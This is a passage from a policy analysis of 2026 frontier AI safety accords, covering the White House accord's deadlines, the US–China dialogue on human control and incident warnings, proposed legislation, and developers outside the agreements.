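CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and the companies met again on 3 December and set deadlines. Each company is to have its internal team and auditor by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word. But each company can still satisfy its own auditor while the total risk rises, because nobody has to add the results together.

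| Initiative | What it covers | Who takes part | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | A request for tools to slow progress later | Individual employees | None |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September | Evaluators, common standards and limits on pace | Anthropic and OpenAI, for the evaluators only | None as a proposal |
| White House accord, September | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Voluntary, with no enforcement mechanism |
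| US–China dialogue, agreed in September | Testing practices, human control and warnings about incidents | The two governments | No reported limits on developers |

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States and China had agreed to hold their dialogue by November. Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

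Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. It would not affect commercial models anyway. A warning channel could help both countries contain an accident, but it gives neither a way to limit how many developers can cause one.

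In the second part of his essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block either step if the risk was unacceptable. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself. Such a law would avoid most of the problems of conditional promises, because it would bind competitors at the same time without requiring them to agree among themselves. But Congress has not passed one, and President Trump has said he opposes rules that would stifle the technology.

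### Developers outside the agreements

Some companies close to the frontier have not signed the White House accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Cohere has not signed either, and neither have the Chinese developers Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek, whose open-weight models were only months behind the leaders in 2026.

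The absence of Moonshot and Z.AI matters most for misuse, because attackers could still download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. Even if the two companies joined, they could not recall existing copies. The American government is also unlikely to persuade them through pressure while it treats their progress as a threat. Bessent said in November that American developers needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

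An agreement can give outsiders a reason to join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Governments could similarly require any company that sells access to a powerful model, including those that host other developers' open-weight models, to join an insurance pool and accept inspections. Someone would then answer for Kimi K3 whenever a hosting company ran it for a paying customer, even if Moonshot was beyond the reach of the courts. People who ran it on their own computers would still be outside the pool.
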